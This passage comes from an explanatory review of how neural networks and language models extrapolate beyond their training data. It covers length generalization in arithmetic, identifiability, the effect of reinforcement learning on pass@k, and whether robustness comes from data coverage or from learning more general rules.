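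The same networks extrapolate almost perfectly if the target is made of straight lines and the training data include every bend. The function |*x*| is two straight lines that meet at zero, so a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can continue it indefinitely. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth doesn't continue with the other 47, even if it has enough units to represent them all.

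### Designs that match the task

Xu and colleagues prove that ReLU networks become linear along any direction away from the origin. The proof covers extremely wide networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, where each weight stays close to its starting value. In experiments with various depths, widths and step sizes, the outputs also became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

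Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks usually extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered all directions. Suppose the rule is to double the input, but all training inputs are positive. A single ReLU unit that outputs max(0, 2*x*) fits every example but gives 0 instead of −10 at *x* = −5. They suggest that missing directions also explain errors from misleading correlations. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, the data don't cover the direction that separates camels from sand.

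A network can extrapolate a nonlinear function if its design includes the nonlinear part. To find the shortest route from one town to all others, a standard algorithm repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start. It takes each neighbour's current distance, adds the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, can copy this procedure. If its designer builds in the step that picks the smallest total, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. In the experiments, such networks predicted well on maps with new sizes, layouts and road lengths.

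If the network adds up the neighbours' contributions instead, the trained parts have to imitate picking the smallest total, and they extrapolate much worse. The two designs differed less within the training range, so a good score on familiar maps doesn't show which design will extrapolate.

Changing the inputs can have a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues gave a network the gravitational term for each pair of objects, it predicted motion better for masses and distances outside its training range. They suggest that pretraining on large unlabelled datasets may produce useful features of this kind. Pretraining might also map unfamiliar inputs to representations similar to those of familiar ones, so the rest of the network would no longer have to extrapolate.

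### When predictions drift to a constant

High-dimensional inputs such as images often lead to a different failure. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The outputs drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each. The researchers found this drift across eight datasets, one of them text, and three loss functions.

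Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's later layers, where the weights respond mainly to a few directions in which the training examples vary. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the layers' constant terms, which together produce something close to the best constant answer. Some inputs, such as images altered on purpose to fool the network, don't cause the drift, and Kang and colleagues have no complete account of when it occurs.

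This is consistent with the results for *x*². The input *x* = 30 is ten times the largest training input, whereas a rotated digit has ordinary pixel values in unfamiliar places. Rocha and colleagues add that a classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit, and that many networks rescale their internal values. They therefore restrict their claim about growing errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no such rescaling.

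Falling back on a constant isn't extrapolation either, since the output no longer depends on the input, but it can be useful. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and abstaining scores zero, the best constant answer is usually to abstain. Networks that Kang and colleagues trained to predict these rewards abstained more often on unfamiliar inputs.

Language models show a related pattern. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studies models that were finetuned on questions and answers. As test questions became less familiar, the models' predictions moved towards the typical answers to the unfamiliar questions in the finetuning data. If most of those answers had been "B", for example, a model would tend to answer "B" to unfamiliar test questions.

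### Why data alone cannot choose a rule

So far, the network's design has determined how it continues outside the data. The identifiability argument explains why something other than the data must always determine this.

Many rules can fit the same data. Suppose a dataset contains every number between −3 and 3, each paired with its exact square. The rule *x*² fits this data, and so does a rule that gives *x*² up to 3 and 6*x* − 9 above 3.

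The next premise is that such rules disagree outside the data. At *x* = 6, one gives 36 and the other 27.

Any score based only on data from the interval is the same for both rules, including the loss on held-out examples from that interval. So whatever makes a learner choose *x*² must be something other than these scores.

The argument is valid, and it applies to networks of any size. In practice, though, competing rules often differ slightly inside the training range, and then enough precise data can tell them apart. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how much noise prevents this. With *n* examples, a typical gap of ε between two rules and noise of size σ, no method can guarantee the right choice with a probability above

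Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 0.01 and the noise 0.1, this limit is 69% for 100 examples. For 10,000 examples it is almost 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

Their main example compares the sine function with the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than about 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on sine values between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 156% of the average size of the sine. When they trained the same kind of network on the polynomial, its predictions outside the training range were similar to the first network's, and they matched neither function.

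A network given sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x* had an error of only 0.3% outside the range, although its error inside was about the same. These inputs repeat every 2π, so every test input matches one in the training range. One of them is also the correct answer, so the success is unsurprising. The experiment shows how much the choice of inputs matters, but it doesn't show that a network could never find the repeating rule itself. The data had no noise, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem sets no limit in that case.

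They also tried to choose between four sets of input features by testing on held-out data. Testing on examples from inside the training range selected the repeating features in 81% of trials, while testing on a little data from just outside the range selected them every time.

### What a preference for the right rule has to show

Every real learner favours some of the rules that fit its data over others, because of its architecture, training method and earlier data. The identifiability argument therefore implies that successful extrapolation depends on whether those preferences happen to suit the task, not that networks must fail.

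TimesFM, a pretrained model for forecasting time series, illustrates this. Aguilar and colleagues gave it sine values without further training, and its error outside the range was only 8.9%. Its bias toward repeating patterns helped here, but it also led the model to continue values from the polynomial as a sine wave, which was almost completely wrong.

A system may fail to extrapolate even when one part of it suits the problem. Another test was to predict how long planets take to orbit their stars. The training set contained only planets less than half as far from their star as the Earth is from the Sun. For wider orbits, a network given the distance and the star's mass had an error of 79%. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of the period, distance and mass, and linear regression on the logarithms reduced the error to 3.8%. A network given the same logarithms still had an error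 of 61%, because its predictions didn't stay linear outside the training data.

Anyone who claims that larger models extrapolate because they prefer better rules therefore has to show that the preference suits many tasks, including ones where nobody chose the design or inputs with the answer in mind. They also have to show that the test lies outside the training data. TimesFM had presumably seen many repeating series, so continuing one more is weak evidence of extrapolation. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar series. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) cites evidence that simple linear or seasonal models have beaten large pretrained models at long-range forecasting.

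### Do the limits apply to language models?

Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute such failures to the structure of neural networks. They prove that the output of a network with one numerical input and sigmoid or similar units approaches a constant as the input moves far from the training range. A second theorem states that some functions fit the data but lie far from anything a model can represent. Its proof requires all the model's building blocks to satisfy the same linear differential equation, whatever their weights. Adjustable sigmoid units don't satisfy any such equation, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks that use them.

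The experiments used networks with three layers of 16 units. Combining subnetworks of different depths cut the squared error in continuing a sine wave from 1.17 to 0.08. On electricity data, the same change reduced the error by 23% at the shortest range but only 1% at the longest. These results show that extrapolation depends on architecture, but they don't establish a limit on all neural networks.

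Rocha and colleagues argue more broadly that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. They say that larger networks only refine an approximation, and that in the known successes a person built in the right structure. They extend this argument to transformers because every transformer layer contains an ordinary feed-forward network, but their experiments with *x*² used networks with one hidden layer.

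This numerical failure doesn't directly apply to language models. Transformers rescale their internal values, so the feed-forward networks inside them don't normally receive inputs anywhere near ten times larger than those in training. A language model also receives "30" as one or more tokens, rather than as an input value ten times larger than 3. To square 30, it can write that 3 × 3 is 9 and add two zeros, using only familiar digits and steps. It may still fail at calculations longer than those it was trained on, which is a different kind of extrapolation.

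Networks can also learn the structure without a person supplying it. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed learned its trigonometric method of addition through training alone. But it had a separate learned representation for each of its 113 numbers, all of which appeared in training, so it couldn't handle a 114th. Similarly, Rocha and colleagues argue that a model which stores a separate representation for each person or object can't apply a rule to a new one. Language models are less restricted, because they can build an unfamiliar name from familiar tokens and use what the text says about it.

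The identifiability argument does apply to transformers, since it makes no assumptions about architecture. Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences whose labels repeated after a fixed number of positions. With standard ways of encoding position, the transformers got almost every label wrong at positions beyond the training range, although they had seen four full repetitions. With an encoding that repeated at the right interval, they made almost no errors. Training didn't reliably find that interval, even when a transformer could in principle learn it. These transformers weren't pretrained, however, and the TimesFM result suggests pretraining can create a bias toward repetition that training on a single task does not.

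## Problems longer, deeper or harder than those trained on

A network that has learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits may or may not be able to add 50-digit numbers. **Length generalization** is success on problems longer than any in training. Addition is a good test because the same short procedure works at every length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on addition written in the ordinary way. The models did no better than guessing on problems five or more tokens longer than any in training.

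### Why longer additions fail

One possible cause is that longer problems contain positions the network has never processed. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. A sum of two 20-digit numbers takes at most 63 characters, including the answer, while a sum of two 100-digit numbers can take 303. If every character is a token and every training problem starts at position 1, the vectors for positions 64 to 303 keep their random starting values.

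Untrained positions can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained every position by packing many examples into each training text and shifting them at random, and the network still failed at longer additions. It also has to work out which digits belong together. The two units digits are four characters apart in 381+619, but 51 apart in a sum of two 50-digit numbers. A network can learn to handle each distance in its training data without learning the general rule for matching digits.

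Long chains of carries are a further difficulty, because random training examples rarely contain them. In 381 + 619 = 1000, a carry starts at the units and passes through every other place, so the first digit of the answer depends on the whole chain. The places to the right affect whether a place sends on a carry only if its own two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network could therefore compute each digit from its own place and the three to its right, and still get all but about one digit in 2,000 right on random examples.

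Transformers also seem to learn addition in a different order from schoolchildren. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes networks that learned to add four numbers below 1,000. They got the highest digits right first and the units digit last, even when the input numbers were written backwards. The units digit doesn't depend on a carry, so a network learning the usual procedure would probably master it first.

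### Reversed digits, labels and better position encodings

Writing the answer backwards, from the units up, makes carries much easier, because the network can work out the carry into the next place from the digits it has added and the answer it has written so far. In 381 + 619, for example, the tens digits 8 and 1 add up to 9. If the network has written 0 in the tens place, a carry must have come in from the units, and another must go out to the hundreds.

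To help the network align the digits, Zhou and colleagues also labelled each place with a letter, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. With both changes, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. With labels and the ordinary digit order, networks could handle longer random sums, but not carry chains longer than those in training. They could handle longer chains too once the training data contained chains of every length up to the maximum.

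McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, instead built the alignment into the network with a position encoding that gives all digits of the same place value the same vector. They trained networks to add reversed numbers of up to 20 digits for one day on a single graphics processor, and the best reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Earlier methods had extended the range only 2.5-fold, and unreliably. With letter labels, networks that differed only in their random seed ranged from nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

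The network extrapolated less here than one might think from the digit counts. During training, the numbering of the places started at a random value between 1 and 100, so the network learned vectors for about 120 places even though no number had more than 20 digits. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding can't go beyond the places covered in training. The network did extrapolate the procedure, applying it to far more digits at once than it had in training.

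Extrapolation did not require extra parameters. In a comparison using older position encodings, the networks that extrapolated best had about a tenth as many parameters as the others, because they applied one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends this idea by increasing the number of repetitions with the length of the problem, and reports better length generalization than its baselines.

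A larger network or a different general-purpose position encoding doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers of three sizes, with nine ways of encoding position, on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs of up to 256. No combination generalized on binary addition or on parity, which here means deciding whether the whole input contains an even or odd number of ones.

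In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) replaces the transformer with a network that applies one local rule at every position and repeats it until nothing changes, so a carry can travel any distance. He reports perfect accuracy on million-digit sums after training on 16 digits, a claim that needs independent confirmation. Wei also argues that a network with less than 100% accuracy on addition hasn't learned the rule. Zhou and colleagues use a less strict standard. They look for success well beyond the training range, but expect any trained network to lose some accuracy at great lengths because training is noisy and computers round numbers.

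### Which procedures transformers generalize

Zhou and colleagues propose a general explanation for why transformers generalize on some tasks but not others. They write solutions in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops because a network of fixed depth can't repeat a step as often as a long input requires. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

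*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets the first condition. The program reads the last number it wrote, stops if that is the target, and otherwise writes the next number. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100. Networks also generalized when they had to sort a list, find its most common symbol, or copy a sequence with no repeated symbols.

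The network failed to copy sequences of only two symbols. When every symbol is different, it can search the original for the symbol it just wrote and copy the next one. In a sequence such as a b a a b, that search finds several matches, so the network has to track its exact position instead. So two tasks that look almost identical to a person can require quite different programs.

The second condition explains why variety in the data matters. When all the training sequences had the same length, networks didn't learn to count beyond that length, presumably because always stopping after the same number of steps fits such data perfectly. Similarly, random sums allow a shortcut that longer carry chains rule out.

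A weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Later work uses a stricter language, C-RASP, in which researchers can often prove that no program solves a given task. C-RASP programs pass information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions meet some condition. They can decide whether an input contains more ones than zeros, but they can't compute the parity of the number of ones.

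Altabaa and colleagues tested how well seven theories predicted whether transformers would generalize to longer inputs on 16 tasks. C-RASP was right on 13, more than any other theory. The circuit class TC⁰ was right on only 8, because training doesn't teach transformers many of the tasks they could in principle solve. C-RASP was wrong about a simple lookup, in which the network finds an earlier copy of a symbol and returns what followed it. Transformers generalized on this task, although C-RASP has no operation for searching by content.

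A task correctly predicted to be easy may still need more training than anyone could provide. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework available, but notes that no general method can calculate how much training a task needs to guarantee generalization. Even for a restricted version of C-RASP, the amount can grow exponentially.

### Whether size helps, and what written steps change

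In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger models do better on problems longer than those they were trained on. They further trained four pretrained LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits. All four did well at those lengths and failed in much the same way on strings of up to 40 bits. They repeated the test with short computer programs in which each line sets a variable to true or false. Models trained on programs of 3 to 8 lines soon failed as the programs got longer, again with little difference between model sizes.

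In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied, from 10 to 20 in training. Accuracy was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that the models count all the ones at once and then look up the answer for that count. Learning the answers for 19 and 20 ones doesn't help such a model with 21. Updating a running answer after every bit would have worked for any count, but the models didn't learn this method.

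Training the models to write out a running answer didn't solve the problem by itself. On strings longer than those in training, they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. This suggests they had trouble finding the right bit to read in a longer input.

Pretrained models did much better when Anil and colleagues showed them a few worked examples and left their parameters unchanged. The task was now to say whether a coin is heads up after a series of people each flip it or leave it alone. Given examples with only three people, a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model could write out a correct solution for 20. When they also trained this model further on prompts that included worked examples, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the solution grew, whereas the error rate of models trained further without such examples jumped at unfamiliar lengths.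 Showing worked examples also helped larger models more, but the results of further training alone did not improve with scale.

So the effect of size depended on how the model learned the task. A larger model was better at continuing a written procedure, but no better at deriving a general rule from a million short strings. The coin task may have been especially suitable, since on the programming task, where the pretrained model started out weaker, combining worked examples with further training gave no clear advantage over further training alone.

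The format of the written steps also matters. Zhou and colleagues had networks write the label of each 1 in the string, followed by the running parity. Most networks trained on more than 35 bits then solved strings of 50. Abbe and colleagues used a format in which each step depends only on the previous one and a single bit of the input. Networks trained on 30 bits solved strings of 50, but at 55 bits success depended on the random seed. Steps that are harder to compute than the answer can make networks generalize worse, as Zhou and colleagues found when they added written steps to the task of finding the most common symbol.

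### Deeper problems

A problem can also become harder without becoming longer. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) separates length from depth with strings of nested brackets. In one task, the network must list the brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. Networks with about a million parameters, trained only on strings of 32 pairs nested 16 deep, got nearly all new strings of that kind right. They got 35% right when only the length changed and none when only the depth changed.

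Training on a range of depths helped, and so did written steps that removed irrelevant brackets one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at depths left out of training. It also gives results for a second task, which was to find the largest group of neighbouring pairs that contain no further brackets. In that task, the size of the group varied instead of the depth.

| Values left out of training | Deepest pair, answer only | Deepest pair, with steps | Largest group, answer only | Largest group, with steps |
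|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Lowest | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

Steps almost closed the gap for values between those in training. They also helped beyond the highest training values, but networks still failed about a third of the time. They hurt performance on the shallowest strings, which have more brackets to remove and need a much longer list of steps than in training. Replacing the steps with dots reduced accuracy at the highest values to zero, so the benefit came from the content of the steps.

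The best-known claim that language models can't handle deep problems comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which tested them on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. According to McLeish and colleagues, it found that GPT-3 struggled with multiplication even after further training on it, and that GPT-4 had difficulty reaching high accuracy even when it wrote out its steps. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) describes similar failures on such tasks after models were shown worked examples. One example split 904 × 74 into 904 × 4 and 904 × 70, then broke those down into single digits.

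Dziri and colleagues suggest that transformers match new problems to similar ones from training instead of working through them systematically. Multiplication allows many shortcuts of this kind. For example, the last digit of 904 × 74 depends only on the two final 4s, so a model can get it right without multiplying the whole numbers. But transformers can sometimes apply a procedure well beyond its training range, as they did in counting and sorting, so the failures on multiplication don't establish a limit on all transformers.

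Shojaee and colleagues at Apple revived the argument in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) for models trained to reason in writing. They tested the models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The models failed once the puzzles became complex enough, which could mean they had never learned a general procedure. Valle and Reid cite three replies from the same year and describe the cause of the failures as still disputed. It could be the architecture or practical limits on text length and computation.

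A model that has learned the rule can still fail abruptly as disks are added, so the failures alone don't show whether it has learned it. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks, 4,095 for 12 and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, writing out the solution for 15 disks takes over 300,000 tokens. A model that knows the procedure but makes a mistake once in a thousand moves, and can't correct it, would solve about 36% of puzzles with 10 disks and fewer than 2% of those with 12.

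Measuring the error rate per move would be more informative. It might stay constant as the puzzle grows, as it did for LaMDA's coin flips, or jump at a certain size. A jump would suggest that the procedure itself had failed to generalize. But longer inputs and the model's own earlier mistakes can also raise the error rate, so an experiment would have to control for both.

The models in these studies are now old, but some of the failures persist when newer models answer without written reasoning. Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained models from several developers three solved examples and turned off their reasoning mode. At size 128, none reached the required 90% on parity, binary addition or deciding whether ones outnumber zeros, although small transformers trained specifically on that last task had generalized to twice that size. With written reasoning, recent models can do much longer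 calculations. For example, GPT-5 managed running totals of over 2,000 numbers in tests by Sinha and colleagues.

### From easy problems to hard ones

For most real questions, nobody can count the steps required. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six standard tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

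P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is higher by 2, it is 88%.

Researchers sorted each test's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. Whether the test questions were easier or harder than the training questions, the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and training sometimes made the model worse than before. Larger models scored higher overall, but their improvements didn't carry over any more reliably to groups of very different difficulty.

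Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Kordi and colleagues cite one by Hase and colleagues (2024), which found that models trained on easy questions do almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how people judge difficulty. A question's school grade, for example, is a poor guide to how hard it is for a language model, so questions that people consider hard may include many that are easy for a model.

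Their own experiment is also limited by its small training sets. Each was a tenth of a test, which is about 76 questions for the smallest test and 1,200 for the largest. The models had already been trained extensively, so these sets may have taught them little that could transfer. On ARC, a science test, training on any group made almost no difference to performance on the others. The results are good evidence that a little training at one level of difficulty doesn't help much at distant levels, but weaker evidence about what a model could learn from a great many easy problems.

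If models transfer best to problems slightly harder than those they trained on, they might reach much harder problems in small steps. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, builds on this idea. A model that has learned short problems answers slightly longer ones, trains on its own answers, and repeats the process with still longer problems. If each round increases the maximum length by 10%, going from 10-digit to 100-digit numbers takes 25 rounds.

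The main danger is that wrong answers become training data and cause more errors in the next round. The method needs a way to discard them, for instance by keeping only answers on which several models agree. Someone must also be able to produce problems at every level of difficulty, which is easy for arithmetic but not for most of the questions in Kordi and colleagues' tests. No person has to supply the longer solutions, but by the end the model has trained on almost every length it can handle.

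### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but it uses a reward as the training signal instead of the correct answer. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This has greatly improved scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, or is only more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

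The dispute depends on a measure called **pass@k**, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@128 roughly measures which problems it can solve at all.

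Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, so pass@1 is 5% and pass@128 is almost 100%. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 80 of the problems and no chance on the other 20. Pass@1 has risen to 72%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@128 has fallen to 80% because the model can solve fewer of the problems.

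Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly has this sharpening effect, because it doesn't improve pass@128 on standard mathematics and programming problems. ProRL, a paper on prolonging this kind of training, and several other papers report that models do learn to solve problems that were out of reach before. These views are hard to decide between using ordinary models, because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining data contained.

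Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer couldn't raise pass@128.

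On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. This matches the argument of Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both for those problems and for problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42%. The problems with 15 to 20 operations were longer than any in either training stage, so the model did extrapolate in depth.

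Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well, because the untrained model almost never solved them. The reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones if they all fail, and there is little left to learn if they all succeed. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on its first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. As the model improves, it begins to solve harder problems occasionally, so training can move on to those, much as it does in self-improvement.

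Pretraining also has to supply the basic steps. In another experiment, the model had practised long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but had seen few or no problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning on both settings failed to transfer the skill when the second made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems with 20 operations in the second setting, even though the pretraining problems in that setting had only two.

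An intermediate stage of ordinary training on problems at the edge of the model's ability also helped. Combining this stage with reinforcement learning gave 10.8% better performance on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone, for the same amount of computation. These experiments reconcile the two sides of the dispute for one small model and one family of problems. They don't test whether a larger model trained on the same data would extrapolate to deeper problems.

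When a model almost never succeeds on its own, another system can provide the first successes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, did this for games such as Sudoku, 2048 and Rubik's Cube. Very small networks learned each game by trial and error, which takes much less compute than having a language model explore it. A language model with 3 billion parameters then learned to imitate their play and continued training with reinforcement learning. It scored an average of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a model with half a billion parameters trained the same way.

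In Sudoku, the success rate rose from zero to 29% after imitation and to 97% after reinforcement learning. The second increase is larger, but it may only be sharpening, meaning that the model became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve. If the model had a 29% chance of solving any given puzzle after imitation, it would already have solved about 99% of them with 13 attempts at each.

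## Better extrapolation or wider training data

When a larger model does better on unfamiliar inputs, it may have learned a more general rule (the rule explanation), or its training data may cover more of the test (the coverage explanation).

Suppose a small model trained on photographs fails to recognize a pencil sketch of a dog, while a larger model trained on a billion web images succeeds. The larger model may have learned the shape of a dog in any medium, but the web images may also include thousands of dog sketches.

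### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can separate the explanations by changing one factor at a time:

| Change | Prediction if larger models learn more general rules | Prediction if wider data explain the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same data | Unfamiliar inputs improve by more than progress on familiar ones would suggest | Inputs far from the data improve little |
| Same model, more data no closer to the test | Some improvement, because more examples help to single out the rule | Little or no improvement |
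| Same model, more data that resemble the test | Improvement | Improvement |

Collecting more web data usually makes the change in the last row, where the predictions agree.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) measures coverage with a number ρ, defined so that any sufficiently common event in testing is at least ρ times as common in training. If ρ is 0.1 and a model gets 5% of test inputs wrong, it must also get at least 0.5% of inputs from the training distribution wrong. A thousand training examples would contain at least five of these errors on average, so the training data can reveal the problem. The resulting theorem guarantees good performance on a different distribution, but only when ρ is above zero. If the test includes enough inputs that could never occur in training, ρ is zero. The paper acknowledges that this requirement rules out most cases of practical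 interest.

### Two accuracies that rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, measuring each model's accuracy on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different one, such as satellite images from later years. For most pairs of distributions, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other. Among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that other researchers collected by nearly the same procedure.

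The line is straight only on a scale that replaces each accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the out-of-distribution value is always 0.5 lower than the in-distribution value. A model with 84% in-distribution accuracy then gets 69% out-of-distribution, and one with 97.7% gets 93.3%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about 4, although both models lie on the same line. A shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence that a larger model has learned a more general rule.

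In tests on several pairs of distributions, changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the shifted one. Larger models trained on the same data therefore did better on the shifted tests too, which contradicts the simplest version of the coverage explanation. But many of these shifts are mild, and the training data probably cover most of a test set like ImageNet-V2. If size gave models an additional advantage on unfamiliar inputs, the larger ones should have risen above the line, and they didn't.

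On some tests, accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a model must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation between the two accuracies can even become negative when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain irrelevant features. For example, a model can use these features to memorize the wrong labels, then make mistakes when the features change.

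The benefit of size alone also varies between tasks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies classifiers that learn what the inputs in each class look like, then choose the class under which a new input is most likely. Larger versions did better in and out of distribution on satellite images and online comments. But on Camelyon17, a smaller model clearly beat one 5.5 times its size on data from the new hospital. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* attributes the larger model's worse result to overfitting on limited training data.

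*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) varies network width and the amount of training data separately, on tabular data. More data improved out-of-distribution performance for most models and tasks. Extra width helped in-distribution, especially with large training sets, but gave only limited gains under distribution shift. The experiments don't show whether the extra examples taught the models a better rule or filled gaps near the test inputs.

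### Effective robustness and CLIP

To find out whether a model handles a shift unusually well, we have to compare it with other models of the same in-distribution accuracy. **Effective robustness**, a measure proposed by Taori and colleagues, does this by subtracting the accuracy that the usual trend predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the trend fitted to ordinary models. This ρ is unrelated to the coverage number above. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, so a model with 75% on ImageNet should get about 63% on ImageNet-V2. If another model with 75% on ImageNet gets 69% on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness is about 6 points.

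CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web, lost only about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2. It also lost much less than earlier models on several other shifted tests, including sketches and objects photographed from unusual angles. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it needs no training on the test's labels.

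Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested what made CLIP so robust. CLIP's developers had already found that model size didn't affect its robustness. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining candidates were CLIP's use of language, its training objective and the mix of images it was trained on.

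To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. Models trained on this text were about as robust as models trained on class labels for the same images. They also trained a network on 15 million images without their captions, then with class labels found by a simple text search. This network performed about as well as one trained by CLIP's method. They concluded that the diversity of the training images accounted for almost all of CLIP's robustness.

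This is consistent with both explanations. A diverse collection may help because it contains images like those in the test, or because its variety forces the network to learn features that work on new kinds of image.

### Sketches in the training data

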